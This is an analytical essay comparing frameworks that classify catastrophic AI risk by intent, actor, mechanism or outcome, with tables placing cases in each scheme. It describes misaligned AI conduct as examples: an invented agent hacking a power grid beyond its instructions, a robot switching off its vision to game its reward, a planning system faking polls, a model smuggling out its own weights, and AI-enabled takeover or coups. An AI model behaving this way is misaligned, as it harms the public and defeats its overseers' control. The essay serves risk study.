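# Choosing a classification axis for AI catastrophe: intent, actor, mechanism or outcome

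## What a classification of AI catastrophe sorts, and for what use

Researchers, companies and governments use classifications of AI catastrophe to group the ways that artificial intelligence could do harm on the largest scale. "Catastrophe" usually covers mass death, social collapse and a lasting loss of human control, though writers set the threshold differently. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, uses the term loosely for harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order.

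*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 lists of categories that deal with AI risk in general. Some sort cases by whether anyone meant harm, others by who or what caused it, how it came about, or what people lost. A list's axis is the single question by which it sorts its cases. A framework is a published list of categories, with or without a stated axis.

### One chain of events, four axes

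An invented case shows how the axes differ. Two companies sell AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. One company learns that the other will launch first, so it skips its last month of safety tests, which would have shown that its agent tends to overreach. A manager at a chemicals firm buys this agent and tells it to disable a rival's main plant for a week. The agent can't find a way into the plant's systems, so it breaks into the control software of the regional power grid and cuts the plant's supply, though nobody told it to touch the grid. The blackout spreads to other regions in mid-January and lasts three weeks. Heating, water supply and hospitals fail, and several hundred thousand people die.

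Without the race between the companies, or the manager's order, or the agent's overreach, those people would be alive. Each axis picks out a different link in the chain:

- The intent axis sorts cases by whether anyone meant harm, which leads to the manager's order. But the manager wanted to damage a competitor and did not want anyone dead, so a sorter still has to decide how much of the harm somebody must have meant.
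- The actor axis sorts cases by who or what caused the harm. The candidates are the manager, the agent and the company that shipped it early.
- The mechanism axis sorts cases by the chain of events between cause and harm. Here that means a commercial race, missing tests, an agent that exceeded its instructions, and a failure that spread through a connected grid.
- The outcome axis sorts cases by the loss at the end: the deaths, and perhaps the wrecked infrastructure.

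The "perhaps" is needed because the grid failure is both a loss in itself and a step towards the deaths. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, splits each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence, which is one way to keep mechanism and outcome apart. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a deadly agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. In the invented case, the hazard would be the AI agent's ability to break into control software, the event the blackout, and the consequence the deaths. Chin concedes that deciding which of several risk sources to call the hazard is somewhat subjective.

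Real accidents have the same layers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

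Anyone who classifies the crash as a technical accident will look for better engineering. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not deny that this might have helped, but they argue that people who sort risks into misuse (deliberate harmful use) and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm, and so miss chances to intervene earlier. They propose adding a structural perspective, which covers risks that arise from incentives and from interactions between many actors. Correcting one person or system would not remove these risks.

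### What makes a classification sound

A sound classification divides its subject by one principle at a time. A library that shelved its books under "novels", "French" and "oversized" would have three places for a large French novel and no rule for choosing among them.

AI frameworks often mix categories that answer different questions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes its four categories as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal causes. "Intentional" and "accidental" describe whether anyone meant harm, while "internal" describes where the cause lies. The categories overlap in the paper's own examples. It places the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use, although once released, such an agent poses the same control problem as the systems in its separate category of rogue AIs. Slattery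 and colleagues' list of harm domains has a similar problem. They acknowledge that AI-generated disinformation is relevant to both "misinformation" and "malicious actors and misuse", since the first heading refers to the kind of harm and the second to the motive.

The categories should also be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that every case fits exactly one of them. Year of birth sorts people this way, but nationality doesn't, because some people have two nationalities and some have none. Koessler and Schuett say that risk classifications typically aim to be both exclusive and exhaustive, but that full coverage is rarely possible in practice. Slattery and colleagues observed that many frameworks give up exclusivity to cover more risks, while others stay short and leave some risks out.

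Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, went furthest towards meeting the standard. They borrowed the logic of fault trees, diagrams that safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. Their version is a series of yes-or-no questions about the creators of an AI technology:

1. Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating it?
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society?
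3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk?
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone?
5. Were they acting for a state?

The first "no" determines the type, and a case with five "yes" answers belongs to the sixth and last type. Every case has a type because each question has only two possible answers.

The tree is rigorous, but when applied to the invented blackout it leaves out the manager who ordered the sabotage, because he did not create the agent. It considers only the company that built the agent, a unified creator that expected its product to matter and intended no harm. The case is therefore classified as "worse than expected" or "willful indifference", depending on whether the company foresaw a substantial risk when it skipped the tests. Critch and Russell say that an exhaustive classification is not necessarily useful. They point out that sorting catastrophes by whether the day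 of the month is a prime number would be exhaustive but worthless for analysis.

Finally, two people who apply the rules separately should put the same case in the same place. This is hard because definitions often depend on facts that a sorter cannot easily observe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) classes a case as misalignment if the AI system knew that it was causing harm its developer did not intend, and as a mistake if it did not know. The paper uses "know" in a very expansive sense. Two investigators with the same logs of the blackout could easily disagree about whether the system "knew" that the failure would spread. Published frameworks seldom include evidence that separate sorters agree, and Slattery and colleagues say they have not yet tested their scheme with outside sorters.

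### One name for several risks, several names for one

Even a well-built list can mislead readers who compare it with another by its headings. Psychologists call using one name for different things a "jingle" fallacy, and using different names for one thing a "jangle" fallacy. Slattery and colleagues found both in writing on AI risk. Their example of a jingle is "privacy", which some authors use to discuss models leaking sensitive information from their training data and others use to mean freedom from government surveillance. Engineers can reduce leaks by removing personal records from the training data, but that doesn't restrain a government that watches its citizens.

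"Systemic risk" has different meanings in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the European Union's AI Act. The report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, uses the term for risks that result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, including risks to labour markets and human autonomy. In the Act, as a footnote in the report warns, the term means risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists four systemic risks, according to Chin: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The report covers all four under its other two headings, malicious use and malfunctions. An official who matched the report to the code by the word "systemic" would therefore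 be comparing different kinds of risk, such as job losses and chemical weapons.

Jangles are usually easier to spot. "Malicious use" in one framework and "misuse" in another refer to mostly the same risks. Near-synonyms cause more trouble. "Rogue AIs", "loss of control" and "misalignment" overlap heavily but are not equivalent. An AI system that knowingly gives its overseers a wrong answer is misaligned in Shah and colleagues' sense, but it may be far from escaping anyone's control. The safe way to compare two frameworks is to compare their definitions and identify which axis each category belongs to.

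### What people use classifications for

One use of a classification is to find risks that nobody has thought of. Koessler and Schuett recommend classifications to AI companies partly for this reason. They give the example of a grid in which researchers at Google DeepMind crossed the technical sources of misalignment with the paths by which it could end in catastrophe. The researchers placed published scenarios in the cells, and two cells, both for catastrophes that arise from several AI systems interacting, stayed empty. An empty cell may mean that the combination is impossible or that nobody has examined it, and it is useful to find out which. Koessler and Schuett also start from an existing list of critical systems and ways in which protection fails, and derive a new scenario in which food supply chains that depend entirely on AI break down because people trust the machines too much.

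A classification can also help people choose safeguards. Shah and colleagues built theirs for this purpose, grouping together pathways to harm that call for similar countermeasures. A developer counters misuse by restricting access to dangerous capabilities and watching for suspicious users. It counters misalignment by training and supervising the system better, and by limiting what the system can do in case the training fails. Both sets of measures would have been relevant to the blackout. Shah and colleagues say their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and advise using the safeguards for every area that a mixed case touches. Overlap between the areas therefore does little harm beyond some duplicated effort.

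Assigning responsibility is a more contentious use, because the label has consequences for the parties. After the blackout, the company would want the case classed as customer misuse, and the manager would want it classed as a product malfunction. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems from medicine to apartheid-era race laws, argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They consider this inescapable and not bad in itself, but an ethical choice and therefore dangerous. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, describe how the EU's AI Act sorts applications into four tiers by potential harm. The law prohibits the top tier, which includes social scoring, and places strict duties on providers of high-risk systems such as medical diagnostics. Chatbot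 users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and spam filters are subject to few or no obligations. Because an application's tier determines the company's legal duties, vague boundaries that a research team could tolerate can lead to legal disputes.

Estimating the total risk places the strictest requirements on the categories. A forecaster can add the probability of catastrophe from misuse to the probability from misalignment only if no case falls under both. Many sorters would place the blackout under both, and simple addition would then count it twice. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example, in which a corporate race leads a company to save money on information security, its model leaks, and someone with malicious aims obtains it. That single catastrophe could fall under three of their four categories. The prime-number scheme would pass this test, since the chance of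 a catastrophe on a prime-numbered day plus the chance on any other day gives exactly the right total, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what to do about the risk.

People also use classifications to explain the dangers of AI to the public. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for a wide audience, with pictures, short stories and a simplified style. They introduce malicious use through the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and compare organisational risks to the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters. For this purpose, a few vivid categories are more useful than a logically perfect hierarchy, and it doesn't matter if the same danger appears under two headings.

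A classification that serves one of these uses well can fail at another. An engineer choosing safeguards can work with overlapping categories, but a forecaster who adds up their probabilities would count some catastrophes more than once. A list of outcomes would help hospitals prepare for a long blackout whatever its cause, but it would not help an AI developer decide whether to vet customers or retrain the model. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to maintain at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risk, since any single one will probably miss something important. Slattery and colleagues built two because they could not fit lists of causes and lists of harms into one scheme.

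### Six frameworks compared

| Framework | Year | Categories | Main axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | 2019 | Misuse; accident; structure | Intent, with a third category for incentives and interactions |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2023 | Malicious use; AI race; organisational risks; rogue AIs | Mixed: intent, mechanism and actor |
| Critch and Russell | 2023 | Diffusion of responsibility; "bigger than expected"; "worse than expected"; willful indifference; criminal weaponization; state weaponization | Actor (the AI's creators), then what they expected and intended |
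| Shah and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | 2025 | Misuse; misalignment; mistakes; structural risks | Intent: which actor, if any, means harm |
| Bengio and colleagues | 2026 | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | Intent, with a third category for effects of widespread deployment |
| Slattery and colleagues | 2026 | Causal list: entity, intent, timing. Domain list: seven areas, from discrimination to AI system safety | Actor and intent in the causal list; mostly outcome in the domain list |

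## Sorting by intent: accident, misuse and structural risk

The intent axis began as a split between accidents, which nobody means to cause, and misuse, in which somebody uses AI to do harm. The two categories came from separate research, and neither group of researchers set out to cover every danger.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted machine-learning researchers to treat accidents as a practical problem. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real-world AI system. Public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, which they thought invited needless speculation. They wrote about an office-cleaning robot instead, and grouped its possible failures by where the design went wrong:

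- The designer specifies the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or it earns its reward for a tidy office by switching off its own vision, so that it finds no mess.
- The objective is right but too expensive to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mislaid phones, but it can't ask about every object.
- The objective is right, but the robot has learned from too little data or the wrong data. It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket, or cleans an office with harsh chemicals that worked on a factory floor.

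AI can therefore do harm without anyone intending it. The same kind of fault could matter on a much larger scale. Amodei and colleagues mention an agent that wrongly but confidently concludes that a region needs more electricity, and overloads the power grid. They list deliberate "abuse" separately, among related problems such as privacy and fairness.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) notes that the AI safety literature dealt with unintended harms, and instead studies the intentional use of AI for outcomes that are harmful from the victim's point of view. Its examples include automated fraud aimed at particular people, attacks with swarms of small drones, and mass surveillance. It expressly excludes threats that arise when actors without malice interact, such as competing groups that neglect safety to get ahead of each other, though it calls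 these threats "real, important, and urgent".

The best-known gap in the accident-misuse split was there from the start, when one report stated it as a limit on its own scope. It became a problem when people combined the two categories and treated them as a complete list.

### Harm without malice or malfunction

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the division into misuse and accidents as a prevailing approach in the field. They challenged it with the example of the railways of 1914. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a series of largely defensive decisions into a world war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused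 them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from misuse and accident by what would have prevented the harm. People who think in terms of misuse imagine the malicious person having different motives or less access, while those who think in terms of accidents imagine a more careful or competent engineer. Both assume that a change in one agent's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. In a structural case, such a change would have left the risk roughly the same, because the situation pushes anyone in it towards the same choice.

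Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe influence in two directions. In one, AI changes the structure. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after a surprise attack. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the other might fear losing those weapons and would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even if no AI system was involved in it. They say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

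Existing structures also shape how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the Uber crash, but they also cite Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary. Work knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents, but he still expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Better engineering would make such weapons safer, but it would not remove the pressure to field them early. Laws and courts can change the incentives for everyone within a country, but no authority can do so between countries, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe call for work on shared norms and institutions. They also want historians and social scientists to join engineers in AI policy, because many of them study how bad outcomes that nobody wanted come about.

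They had offered structure as a way of looking at risk, but other writers soon made it the third item on a list. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks together for organisations to manage. Bengio and colleagues (2026) also list three categories, but their third, systemic risks, covers AI's effects on society. That section has no chapter on races between developers, which are an example of structure affecting AI.

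### A perspective or a category

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) objected to this use of the term. They argue that structure is primarily a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, including one that others classify as accident or misuse. It therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) is structural.

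Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already suggested asking why an avalanche's slope became so steep instead of what set the snow moving. Clarke and Whittlestone, who use the same analogy, add the practical point that many people could set off the avalanche, so anyone who relies on controlling hikers has to stop all of them. The analogy also explains why the question about proportions fails. If a hiker's step on a steep slope starts an avalanche that kills ten people, all ten would have lived had the slope been gentler or had the hiker not taken the step. The slope and the step each account for all ten deaths, so the deaths can't be divided between them.

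According to Clarke and Whittlestone, an analyst can answer two other questions: how important structural causes are for a particular risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, wrote that "the large majority" of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. If this is a statement about structural risk's share of the total, it is what Clarke and Whittlestone had advised against in a text that Krueger recommends as a primer in the same post. It makes better sense as a claim that incentives are a major cause in most routes to catastrophe, which could be true even if most of those routes also involve a misaligned AI system.

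Clarke and Whittlestone use the Uber crash to show that one event can have several descriptions. They see incompetence in the engineers' decision to disable the emergency brake, which makes the crash partly an accident, and they see structural causes in the competition that encouraged the decision. (They write that a passenger died, but the victim was a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg.)

The official investigation complicates the story further. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, so the technology was more at fault than their account suggests.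 The NTSB named as the probable cause the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. It listed further contributing factors:

- Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture
- Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The NTSB's statement of causes does not list competition. Uber said it had disabled emergency braking to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). That is compatible with a wish to impress, since a car that brakes erratically makes a poor demonstration. But the structural reading depends on evidence about the engineers' motives that the NTSB's finding does not provide. The finding does support the broader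 point about perspectives, since an investigator could start with the driver, the software, the company or the state regulator and find a real cause each time.

Clarke and Whittlestone leave room for a structural category, since they accept that some risks involve neither malice nor incompetence. In one of their examples, competent and well-meaning people hand over more and more control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily, a process that other writers call gradual disempowerment. One option is to reserve the label "structural" for such risks. Another is to apply it wherever structural causes are especially important, but Clarke and Whittlestone warn that this category would have vague boundaries. In a later comment under the post, Clarke doubted that it was worth sorting cases by whether they were "mostly" due to malice, incompetence or incentives,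 because the meaning of "mostly" is unclear.

*Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (Clarke, 2022) has no structural branch and classifies structural cases by their outcome instead. It puts the nuclear example under technologies that cause extinction or unrecoverable collapse, and the long-run effects of competition under "AI-enabled dystopia".

### Kilian's classification of structural risk

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, a paper last revised in May 2025, tries to turn structural risk into a classified category after all. It builds on Clarke and Whittlestone's division between AI risks with structural causes and other risks that AI helps to cause, and adds a heading for feedback:

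- *Antecedent structural causes* are existing conditions that make AI more dangerous. A developer in a commercial or geopolitical race releases a misaligned model before testing it thoroughly, for example.
- *Antecedent AI system causes* are technical developments that change the conditions. Kilian's examples include social media algorithms that push users towards more extreme content, and AI that lowers the skill needed to design weapons.
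- *Deleterious feedback loops* are cycles in which conditions and technology drive each other. Companies cut corners to keep up with competitors, governments invest more because they distrust other governments, and the investment intensifies the commercial race.

Kilian identifies trust, power and incentives as the forces driving all three kinds of risk, and traces them from individuals and companies up to states and the whole world. A company that skips a safety standard under market pressure and a state that puts untested AI into its defence systems would fall at different levels of this framework.

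The scheme does not meet the objection. Race dynamics appear as an example under both the first and third headings. Kilian also writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, which leaves little to distinguish the third heading from the others, and calls the ordering of causes "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". The boundary with misuse is not firm either, since one of the paper's examples of an antecedent AI system cause is somebody using AI to design a bioweapon. Kilian concedes that structural risks "can be framed more clearly as a perspective". The headings describe the parts that structure can play in a causal story, and an analyst could use them to check that a story is complete, but they do not provide a rule for deciding whether a particular catastrophe is structural.

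Kilian's proposed risk index is more promising. It would track how fast AI spreads, how deeply businesses and armed forces build it into their work, whether AI policy is improving, and how dependent people and organisations have become on it. Analysts would put the measures on a common scale and combine them into a score for a country or for the world, much as political risk ratings do. Kilian says the measures would quantify the forces behind many risks, not any specific risk. This fits Clarke and Whittlestone's view well, because the index would estimate how much underlying conditions raise the chance of catastrophe without anyone having to decide which catastrophes count as structural.

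Its weakness is the data. For instance, Kilian suggests press reports as one measure of military use, but the number of reports could rise because journalists have become more interested or fall because armies have become more secretive.

### What the intent axis separates

The split between accident and misuse has survived these criticisms because people can respond to the two kinds of harm in different ways. Unlike a badly specified objective, a would-be attacker can fear prison and can look for a way around a safeguard.

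Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, base their countermeasures on this difference. They define misuse by intent, excluding accidents and incompetent use, and look for a way to intervene at each step a misuser has to take. A developer can check customers against lists of known scammers and suspected terrorists. A social media platform can slow the spread of AI-generated propaganda. Afterwards, the authorities can punish the offender to deter others, especially if the developer can trace text back to the user who generated it. These measures would not help with accidents such as a cleaning robot breaking vases.

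According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers might make frontier AI companies more careful about accidents, but they will never replace the police in dealing with deliberate attacks, because people can't buy insurance for attacks they commit themselves.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses intent to separate two professions, assigning unintended behaviour to safety specialists and adversaries to security specialists. But it also uses "misuse" to describe a user relying on a model's mistaken medical advice, although nobody in that case wants to cause harm. Readers therefore have to check whether an author means "misuse" to imply intent.

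Deterrence and engineering can each reduce both misuse and accidents. Many of the measures against misuse that Anderljung and Hazell discuss are engineering, such as removing sexual images from training data to make a model worse at producing them. Liability and insurance can reduce accidents because the companies that sell faulty software respond to deterrence. The more dependable difference is that a safeguard against misuse has to withstand a person who is trying to defeat it, which a safeguard against accidents usually doesn't.

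### What it hides

Intent is hard to determine when motives are mixed or disputed. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that the concept of "misuse" is contentious and political, because people disagree about which outcomes are harmful. They cite the US export controls of October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips partly to prevent surveillance that the US government considered misuse. Officials who run such surveillance may sincerely describe it as public safety. One chain of events can also involve people with different intentions. For example, researchers might publish a language model to build their reputations, and a propagandist might then use it to spread falsehoods. The label "misuse" fits what the propagandist did, but it draws attention away from the researchers' incentive to publish.

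Known side effects fit the split badly too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites an industrial waste facility that regularly leaks a small amount of toxins as an example of an accident. The owner does not want to poison anyone, but after the first few leaks can foresee the next. A two-way split puts this owner in the same category as an engineer whose careful design failed in a way nobody could have predicted, whereas lawyers recognise several grades between deliberate harm and pure bad luck.

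The largest omission is harm that arises even when everyone acts sensibly by their own lights. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues from three past technological disasters that an individual AI company may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice" but through ordinary organisational dynamics, even if it completes all its safety procedures. Disasters in other fields can show that such drift happens, but not how likely it is in an AI company. The argument is stronger for competition between organisations. A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor and leave the overall danger much the same. Deterring attackers or fixing bugs would not solve this problem.

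Measures that act on shared conditions can also reduce several kinds of risk at once. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers mandatory risk assessments by outsiders with full access before a system's release, and finds it plausible that many measures like this would lower the chance of both an AI takeover and catastrophic misuse. A funder with separate budgets for misuse and accidents could undervalue such measures, because each budget would show only part of the benefit.

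*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, shows how the gap can persist. Its risk list covers misuse, unintended behaviour and harms that emerge from how people and AI systems interact. Structural risks are "not a design target" of the list, although the proposal leaves room for auditing them in some other way. An auditor can compare a company's conduct with its own safety policy and with the law, but if five companies are racing each other, none of them can correct that alone after an audit.

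## Sorting by actor: who or what causes the harm

In the hypothetical blackout, the manager wanted harm, the AI agent performed the act, and a court would probably hold the agent's maker responsible, perhaps together with the manager. Frameworks that sort by actor differ on whether the cause is whoever intended the harm, whoever carried it out, or whoever is responsible for it.

### Who wants the harm

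Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort by the actor who wants the harm. They define their areas by abstract features such as "which actor, if any, has bad intent", and not by subjects such as cyberattacks. This gives four areas:

- *Misuse*: the user is the adversary. A hacker has an AI system attack critical infrastructure, against the developer's intent.
- *Misalignment*: the AI system is the adversary. In one of the paper's scenarios, a system that helps to plan a city wants every neighbourhood to have the same layout. It fakes polls and hides complaints so that the planners adopt its design.
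- *Mistakes*: there is no adversary, only a complicated world. An agent that runs a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes an outage.
- *Structural risks*: many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault. AI systems might gradually take over so many political and economic responsibilities that people lose control.

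Shah and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted insider, a concept from computer security, because the model may be the adversary. A case can also have two adversaries. In their example, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. Both have bad intent, so the question of who or what causes the harm has two answers.

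"Bad intent" also describes people better than it describes software. The paper has a broad test of what a system "knows", so a lending system that is biased against minority applicants counts as misaligned, though few people would call it an adversary. Here, "misalignment" means only that the fault lies in the model or its training.

### Who performs the act

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and which agent causes them. It counts only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe. Humans could cause one by mistake, for instance by giving a robot army a wrong command. They could also cause one deliberately, or by accepting a small chance of disaster for profit or fame. An AI system could cause one through its own bugs or because its goals conflict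 with human values. Other categories cover AI that serves malevolent people, the interaction of many agents, and cases with no agent at all, such as a question-answering system whose predictions look good but are bad.

In this scheme, a fault can change category as AI improves. Turchin and Denkenberger would treat a flaw in a simple system's goals as human error, but they regard a system with its own goals and a model of itself as an agent. Even when such a system is the agent, they blame its misaligned acts on AI safety researchers, or on the organisation that did too little safety research.

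Their treatment of the Uber crash shows how hard it is to pick one agent. They first list it as human error, because the safety driver was not watching the road. Later in the section they argue that most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should focus on it, and for this crash they recommend better recognition of pedestrians. The NTSB's findings support both readings. But a framework with a separate column for each agent needs a rule for choosing between them, and "main contributor" doesn't provide one.

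*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), uses only three categories. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In misalignment, AI systems pursue goals different from what people intended. Systemic risks emerge when AI becomes part of complex social systems, and no single actor intends them. The chapter sorts risks by "who or what bears primary responsibility", meaning causal responsibility, which an AI system can bear even though it cannot be held legally liable.

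The taxonomy has a separate list of "risk amplifiers", such as race dynamics, accidents and corporate indifference, which make every category of risk more likely and more severe. This separates actors from the conditions they act in. It also leaves no category for a company that knowingly accepts a danger to the public for profit. Such a company appears only as an amplifier of other risks.

### Who is answerable

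Critch and Russell give that company a type to itself, because they sort by accountability. Their yes-or-no questions about a technology's creators lead to six types:

1. *Diffusion of responsibility.* No unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by over a trillion dollars in minutes.
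2. *"Bigger than expected".* A unified group created the technology but did not expect a major impact on society. In one story, a chatbot for personal stress becomes so popular that over half of people in their twenties use it regularly. It advises whole groups of friends to get away from what is stressing them, and they leave their jobs or colleges together.
3. *"Worse than expected".* The creators expected a major impact but no substantial risk. An email assistant learns that people accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about the recipient, and over several years its users become excessively distrustful of others.
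4. *Willful indifference.* The creators foresaw harm but did not intend it. A company's automated testing discovers that the company gains users when they cause one another problems that only its products can solve. Some employees object, but the strategy is profitable, and an outside auditor can't make enough sense of the system to find fault.
5. *Criminal weaponization.* The creators intended harm but did not act for a government. Terrorists are an example.
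6. *State weaponization.* The creators intended harm and acted for a government, in war, civil war or law enforcement.

Critch and Russell chose accountability because it affects where to look for new risks and which policies might work. The middle types also separate degrees of fault that would be grouped together if harms were divided only into accident and misuse. The creators of the email assistant failed to ask users how they felt, while the company in the fourth story had heard the complaints and continued anyway.

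How the tree classifies a case depends on what the sorter counts as "the technology" and whom the sorter counts as its creator. Each trading program in the flash crash presumably had an owner, so a sorter who considered one program at a time would find an accountable company. The case belongs to the first type only if the technology is all the programs together.

The fifth type has a related problem. Its question is about creators, but Critch and Russell illustrate it with other people's products, such as delivery-drone software that someone alters so that the drones carry explosives. The software's original creators meant no harm, so their answers lead to one of the earlier types. The second type even includes the "unexpected repurposing of a research prototype". Treating whoever alters the software as the creator of a new system would solve the problem for the drone software, but not for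 a criminal who uses a product exactly as the company shipped it.

### When the developer is the wrongdoer

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI systems that companies use internally, describes a case that tests all these frameworks. An executive at an AI company and a few trusted researchers receive unrestricted access to the company's next-generation system. Without proper oversight, they begin using it to consolidate their own power. Suppose the system does exactly what the executive wants, and the executive sets the company's goals.

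This case fits none of Shah and colleagues' definitions. Misuse requires a user to cause harm against the developer's intent, but here the user and the developer want the same thing. Misalignment requires the AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, but this system is obedient. A mistake requires harm that the developer did not intend, and structural risks cover only harm that no human or AI intends, but the executive intends to take power.

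The same reasoning excludes any harm that a user and a developer both want. If a government commissioned a surveillance system to crush its opposition, and a company willingly built it for that purpose, the result would not be misuse under this definition.

A defender could reply that the developer is the organisation, not its chief executive. An executive who plots without the board's knowledge could then count as a malicious user, which would make the case misuse. This answer fails if the board approves the plan or the executive controls the board. Critch and Russell criticised an earlier classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy because it assumed that the creators of an AI system have a unified intention. The phrase "the intent of the developer" is open to the same objection.

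Shah and colleagues call their areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Under misuse, they warn that AI may concentrate power in the hands of those who control it, because a bad actor who can automate more tasks depends less on other people. They list the stability of dictatorships under structural risks. They also recommend limiting how many people can access model weights on their own, which would hinder an executive planning to misuse the model as well as a thief. But most of their measures against misuse rely on the developer to monitor users, and an executive who runs the company could order that monitoring to stop.

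How much this matters depends on whether such a seizure of power is plausible. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which cites their work, explains that even dictators currently rely on other people, who can abandon or overthrow them. Loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could remove that check. The people who exploited them might be a country's enemies, politicians already in office, or insiders at the companies that built the systems, who could, for example, plant hidden instructions in a military system.

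This argument assumes the AI system will obey whoever is in charge. A system that reliably refused to help with a coup would restore some of the lost check, unless the plotters could retrain it. The plotters would also have to trust the system, because they could not easily use other people to supervise it. A misaligned system might take power for itself.

Several works from 2025 and 2026 have a category for power grabs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* places them under "power-concentrating mechanisms", and *AI Behind Closed Doors* treats the use of AI against elected governments as a separate risk. The second paper also considers an unintentional version, in which governments come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations. MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the website of Slattery and colleagues' repository, has a subdomain for "power centralization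 and unfair distribution of benefits". It describes the result as greater inequality, which fits a monopoly better than a coup.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay Dario Amodei wrote as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, divides misuse by purpose. Gizmodo reported that his concerns include "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power". Quartz summarised the same essay by actor, as misuse by individuals and misuse by states. Quartz's labels leave out a company that tries to seize power, which Amodei's second heading covers. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, Amodei follows his warning about authoritarian governments with one about "AI companies themselves", which could use their products to brainwash their customers.

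The frameworks would place the executive's coup as follows:

| Framework | Category for the coup | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | None of the four areas | The harm matches the developer's intent |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse | A person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, and the developer's wishes don't matter |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | AI aligned with malevolent humans | The system faithfully serves people with harmful aims |
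| Critch and Russell | Criminal weaponization | The creators intend harm and don't act for a state |
| Amodei | Misuse for seizing power | The aim is power, whoever pursues it |
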